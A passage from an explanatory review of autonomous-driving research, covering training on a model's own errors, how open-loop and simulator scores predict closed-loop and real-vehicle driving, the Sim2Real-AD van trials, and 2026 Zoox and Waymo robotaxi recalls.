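A third model, LAW, never hit a pedestrian before the extra training, because it hardly moved. Training can also cause this kind of failure. When Luo and colleagues left the matching scenes without a pedestrian out of training, ReCogDrive learned to brake whether or not anyone was there. Its open-loop rate of collision-free plans rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but its progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 66.9% to 22.4%.

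They also tested ReCogDrive in a real car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed safely in 1 of 5 trials, the open-loop version in 4 and the closed-loop version in 2. The team suspects that closed-loop training concentrated on the first point of each plan, because the simulated car followed only that point. With five trials each, the difference between 4 and 2 could also be due to chance.

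*LaWanle* applied DAgger to a lane-keeping model that wasn't designed for junctions. Ordinary training on recorded drives raised the model's share of completed turns in AlpaSim from 19% to 51%, and DAgger raised it to 76%. After both stages, the model also completed 56% of turns in Odyssey, up from 11%, and 47% in HUGSIM, up from 3%, though it hadn't trained in either simulator. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the completion rates in the three simulators by 9 to 15 points.

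The team then tried recovery data that was easier to produce, pushing the car off its line and training the model to return. The model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a version that trained equally long without the new data. But in normal driving, it completed no more turns than that version. At least for turns, training on artificial errors is apparently a poor substitute for training on the model's own errors.

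*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) trained a SimLingo-based model on expert takeovers, as Zhong and colleagues did, and raised its closed-loop success rate on Bench2Drive by 8.9 points.

It also addresses permanent stops. Many CARLA drivers have a hand-written "creep" rule that pushes the car forward when it is stuck, which is risky if the car has stopped for a good reason. The team trained the model on takeovers in which the expert got a stuck car moving. Without the creep rule, the model's timeout rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than SimLingo's, and its driving score was 7.3 points higher.

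Closed-loop reinforcement learning needs no expert to show the right action. The model drives and becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to a reward. It faces the consequences of its own errors, but, as with braking, it can't learn a recovery it never attempts. *CLEAR* (2026) uses a reward that resembles CARLA's driving score and trains in CARLA for about six days on 100 million samples, compared with the 51,000 added samples that Zhong and colleagues needed with an expert. *CRAFT* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved closed-loop results on Bench2Drive for three kinds of driving model, including a driving VLA.

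### Better training or a supervisor?

In the example of a model that is lost after its first error, the car was off track for an average of 4.9 of its 100 decisions. Training that halves the error rate lowers this to 2.5. A supervisor that gets the car back on track within five decisions lowers it to about 0.5, even though it prevents no errors. This favours supervision, but only for errors that the car can undo. The car cannot recover from a collision, so the supervisor must act beforehand, which it can do only if its own detector finds the hazard.

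A supervisor also can't make up for a weak driving model in ordinary traffic. SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 did better than BridgeDrive alone on Fail2Drive's changed routes (81.0% vs. 75.0%) but worse on the standard ones (85.7% vs. 95.0%).

The strongest reason to use both is that some failures leave much less time to respond than others. A heading error in a junction can put the car off the road within seconds, before a VLM has chosen a manoeuvre, and braking halfway through a turn leaves the car in the path of other traffic. The driving model therefore has to correct the error itself, and training on its own drives is the best-supported way to teach it to do so. A slow search with a fast safety check is most useful when the car is stuck behind an obstacle, because the car usually has several seconds to spare and its way out may not have appeared in any training drive.

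## What simulator failures say about cars on the road

Nearly all the failures described so far happened on recorded scenes or in simulators. Extending these findings to real cars requires assuming that a model's results on recordings predict how it drives in closed loop, and that its driving in a simulator predicts its driving on a road. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

### From open-loop scores to closed-loop driving

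*DriveHierarchy* (2026) gives the most direct comparison for VLMs. Fifteen models answered 14,000 questions about scenes from public driving data sets, then drove 100 scenarios in CARLA. The driving score multiplies progress along the route by safety and efficiency. The table shows seven of the models, with their ranks among all 15 in brackets.

| Model | Question score | Driving score |
| --- | --- | --- |
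| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 54.5 (1) | 9.4 (2) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.6 (2) | 3.5 (5) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.5 (3) | 12.6 (1) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.3 (6) | 0.7 (11) |
| ReasonDrive | 43.1 (12) | 4.2 (4) |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 39.3 (14) | 1.2 (7) |
| DriveLM | 38.3 (15) | 0.02 (15) |

Models that answered questions better generally drove better. The rank correlation between answering and driving was 0.66 for questions about a single frame, 0.60 for questions that required combining views or moments, and 0.42 for questions about what would happen next. With only 15 models, the 0.42 could easily be due to chance. All the models drove badly, so the differences near the bottom of the ranking mean little.

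Fine-tuning gives stronger evidence of a link between answering questions and driving. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on the kinds of question it was worst at raised its question score from 45.1 to 66.0 and its driving score from 0.9 to 8.0, although the training included no driving. Better scene understanding is the obvious explanation, but the model may also have learned to give more precise answers in the required format.

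In *Bench2Drive-VL*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2026) ask the model questions while it is driving. A program with access to the simulator's true state supplies the right answers, even after the car has left its lane or the road. They tested three small VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3-2B), each with camera images or an overhead map, and with or without a chain of reasoning questions before the decision. The success rate was either 0 or 20% in all 12 settings, which suggests that they tested very few routes.

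Calculated from the published scores for the 12 settings, the rank correlation between the driving score and the score for choosing direction and speed is 0.85, which is unsurprising because the car carries out that choice. For the question of whether the car needs to brake and why, the correlation is only 0.08. With camera images, the chain of questions raised Qwen's score on the braking question from 57.7 to 62.9 but lowered its driving score from 58.9 to 42.2. These figures are rough, but they don't support the idea that a model that explains braking well will also drive well.

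*BENCH2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested four VLMs built for driving: DriveLM, Dolphins, EM-VLM4AD and OmniDrive. These models produce text, so a second, general model converted their output into steering, throttle and brake commands. Success rates on Bench2Drive's 220 routes ranged from 2.7% to 13.0%. DriveLM succeeded on 5.0% to 10.5% of the routes, although it had matched reference answers very well in Xie and colleagues' open-loop test.

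Some of these failures come from converting the models' text into controls. Dolphins completed 10.0% of routes when LLaMA-3-8B chose the controls from a fixed list and 2.7% when LLaVA-1.5-13B did. Adding a speed to DriveLM's instructions raised its success rate from 9.1% to 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues didn't run the same models open-loop, so the benchmark shows that the models drive poorly but not how much open-loop scores overstate their ability.

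### Which open-loop score matters

For planners that output trajectories, how well open-loop results predict closed-loop driving depends heavily on the open-loop measure. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They also looked at average trajectory error, which would have a rank correlation of −1 with driving score if it predicted the score perfectly. They report −0.36 across seven planners, but the figures in their table give −0.14. With so few planners, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

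NAVSIM's composite score, which combines collisions, staying on the road and progress, did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Progress alone reached 0.83 and collision avoidance only 0.45. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, so that measure could hardly separate them. One planner, SafeDrive, had the best collision score but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since Bench2Drive penalises slow driving.

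None of the eight planners uses a language model. A high correlation across planners also doesn't guarantee that changing one of them will improve it. Luo and colleagues' training made AutoVLA much better in open-loop tests but doubled its pedestrian collisions in closed-loop tests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats NAVSIM-style scores as proxy evidence and recommends combining them with a closed-loop test in which other traffic reacts.

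### Images and traffic in simulators

A closed-loop simulator can still mislead if its images make hazards harder to detect than they are on the road. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in scenes reconstructed from real drives. The object detector inside the planner UniAD scored 0.380 on real images and between 0.107 and 0.265 on reconstructed images from the same positions, depending on the reconstruction method. Even the best method lowered the score by 30%, and UniAD's plans differed by an average of 0.41 metres from those it made on the real images.

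Detection gets worse as the simulated car moves away from the recorded path. In HUGSIM, one of the simulators in the *LaWanle* study of turns, the detector's score fell from 0.241 to 0.197 when the car was three metres to the side. A car that drifts out of its lane therefore gets worse images when it needs to recover, and poor rendering may be partly responsible if it crashes. AETHER marks each moment of a run as trusted only if the car is close enough to the recorded path for detection to remain reliable. AlpaSim wasn't in the comparison, so its detection may worsen by a different amount.

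CARLA avoids this problem because its world is complete in every direction, but its graphics look artificial. *Cam2Sim* (2026) combines the two approaches by rendering CARLA scenes with images reconstructed from a real drive. In one urban scene, a driving model behaved more realistically with these images than with CARLA's own graphics.

How other road users behave matters as much as the images. In many reconstructed scenes, the surrounding cars repeat their recorded movements. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the recording car did, the car behind will drive into it. Li and colleagues found that replaying traffic inflates the collision rate but leads to an undercount of the collisions the ego vehicle causes. One possible reason for the undercount is that a slow ego vehicle falls behind the recorded traffic and has fewer cars nearby to hit.

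These distortions affect some results more than others. The front collisions that Cercola and colleagues counted don't depend on whether traffic behind the car reacts, although poor image quality could have contributed to them.

### From CARLA to a full-size van

*Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) moved three driving models from CARLA to an electric Ford van without training them on real driving. All three learned by reinforcement learning, and two used language only to calculate the reward. VLM-RL's reward came from a model that compared images with phrases such as "clear road" and "collision". DriveVLM-RL also used a VLM to describe risks such as a crossing pedestrian. ChatScene-SAC had a hand-written reward. After training, each model was a small network that did not read or write text.

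In CARLA, these networks originally received a perfect overhead map of their surroundings. A real van has to build that map from a camera, and it responds to steering and throttle differently from the simulated car. The team changed the controls, then the map, and retrained the networks after each change. The table shows the percentage of routes completed in CARLA, followed by the number of runs that ended at a red light after both changes.

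| Model | Original | New controls | New controls and camera-based map | Red lights run, of 30 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatScene-SAC | 63 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| VLM-RL | 40 | 37 | 20 | 16 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 57 | 37 | 27 | 13 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the red-light running to the camera-based map. The traffic lights on that map overlapped with those on the perfect map by less than 1%, so the networks had little reliable information about them. But VLM-RL may have had trouble with red lights even with the perfect map. With that map and the original controls, it completed 40% of routes and collided on about 10%, so around half of its runs must have ended some other way.

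Language is an unlikely cause, because ChatScene-SAC was trained without language and also ran red lights in 12 of 30 runs. The failures look like those of a driving VLA that misreads signals, but these networks did not interpret rules in words.

The networks, trained in a single CARLA town, also did badly on unfamiliar roads. In four other towns, DriveVLM-RL completed at most 10% of routes with or without the changes for the van, so the new towns alone were enough to make it fail.

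The van trial took place on one day in December 2025, at up to 15 km/h and with a safety driver on board. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

| Task | VLM-RL successes | DriveVLM-RL successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow a car | 14 | 18 |
| Pass a stationary obstacle | 5 | 16 |
| Respond to a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian | 2 | 15 |

The safety driver had to intervene in 16 of VLM-RL's attempts at the stop sign and 4 of DriveVLM-RL's. DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 75% to 90% of attempts at each task, compared with 27% of its runs in CARLA. The van's tasks were short and slow, while the CARLA routes had dense traffic and traffic lights, so the higher success rates don't mean that the model drives better on real roads. The CARLA results also gave little indication of how much the two models would differ at the stop sign. After both changes, DriveVLM-RL had completed 8 of 30 runs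 in CARLA and VLM-RL 6.

Recordings would also have been misleading. DriveVLM-RL handled the stop sign in 15 of 20 attempts when it drove the van. When the team replayed images of the stop sign and pedestrian to the same network, it lowered its requested speed only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h, which looks like a failure to brake. The team treats the replay only as a check that the network responds to hazards.

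Huang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how well a transferred model will do:

reward(road) ≥ reward(simulator) − *C*₁*ε*(map) − *C*₂*ε*(control) − *C*₃*δ*/(1 − *γ*)²

The two *ε* terms are the errors in labelling the camera image and in following the commanded speed. *δ* measures how much the maps the network receives on the road differ from those in its training, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. The *C*s are constants. *γ* sets how much future rewards count. In training it was 0.98, so the last term is 2,500*C*₃*δ*, and even a *δ* of 0.01 subtracts 25*C*₃. The formula shows what to improve, but it is probably too loose to predict a success rate, and it doesn't cover new road layouts.

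### Language models in real test vehicles

*A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform at Purdue University in which a VLM influences decisions during the drive. The team tests it in a Lexus on a closed track and in a parking lot. Conventional software detects objects, locates the car and follows a path. Every three seconds, the car sends a request to a VLM in the cloud, which chooses among manoeuvres such as following, yielding and overtaking, and adjusts how sharply the controllers react. If a passenger says "The traffic is too slow", for example, the VLM can choose to overtake.

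The platform measures delay, correctness and computing load with real sensors and repeatable scenes. Recording the paths in advance makes the trials comparable but limits the failures they can reveal. The VLM can choose to overtake when it should yield, but it can't draw a path through an obstacle. At 50 km/h, the car travels 42 metres between requests, so the conventional software has to handle any sudden events.

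Zhang and colleagues also ran physical tests, using small robots that followed lanes on a model road. OmniDrive completed 82% of runs on one robot and 86% on another, compared with at most 13.0% of routes in CARLA, but as with the van, the physical task was much easier.

### Robotaxi incidents in 2026

On June 20, 2026, a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary, drove into heavy smoke at an active fire scene that had no cones around it. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed out with remote guidance from a Zoox employee. Zoox recalled all its vehicles, as Barmann (2026) reports in *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*. The recall report to the US road safety regulator, quoted in the article, says the driving software "may fail to detect heavy smoke".

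In June, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona. According to Barmann, the cars had failed to recognise freeway construction zones or closed ramps. Waymo had already paused its freeway service.

Both cases resemble failures in simulators. Smoke is an unfamiliar hazard without a solid surface, and the Zoox car needed outside help to recover. The Waymo incidents resemble Fail2Drive's construction sites and blocked roads. But neither the quoted passages of the Zoox report nor the account of Waymo's recall mentions a language model. The resemblance doesn't show that the cars used one, because PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++, which have no language model, also fail at altered construction sites.

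Knowing that a company uses a language model wouldn't establish the cause of an incident either. The company might use it only in training, as in the van experiment, or to give advice that the planner can override. To attribute an incident to the language component, investigators would need the car's logs and, ideally, a rerun of the same scene with that component switched off or its output replaced.

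### Why a simulator can't give a crash rate

A crash rate combines how often a car meets each kind of situation with how often it crashes there:

crashes per million km = sum of (encounters per million km) × (chance of a crash per encounter)

A simulator test can estimate how likely a car is to crash in the situations its designers chose, but not how often those situations occur on the road. In AlpaSim, Alpamayo 1.5 hit the stopped lead car in 13 of 24 scenes, or 54%. At that rate, a car would crash about 5 times per million kilometres if it met such a situation ten times in that distance, and about 540 times if it met one 1,000 times. The 54% might also change with real images or a different controller.

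Comparisons within a simulator, such as the matched runs in which that lead car either stopped or drove on, are more reliable because they don't depend on how common the situation is. Researchers could repeat this comparison on a closed track with a soft dummy car to find out whether Alpamayo also brakes too little outside the simulator.
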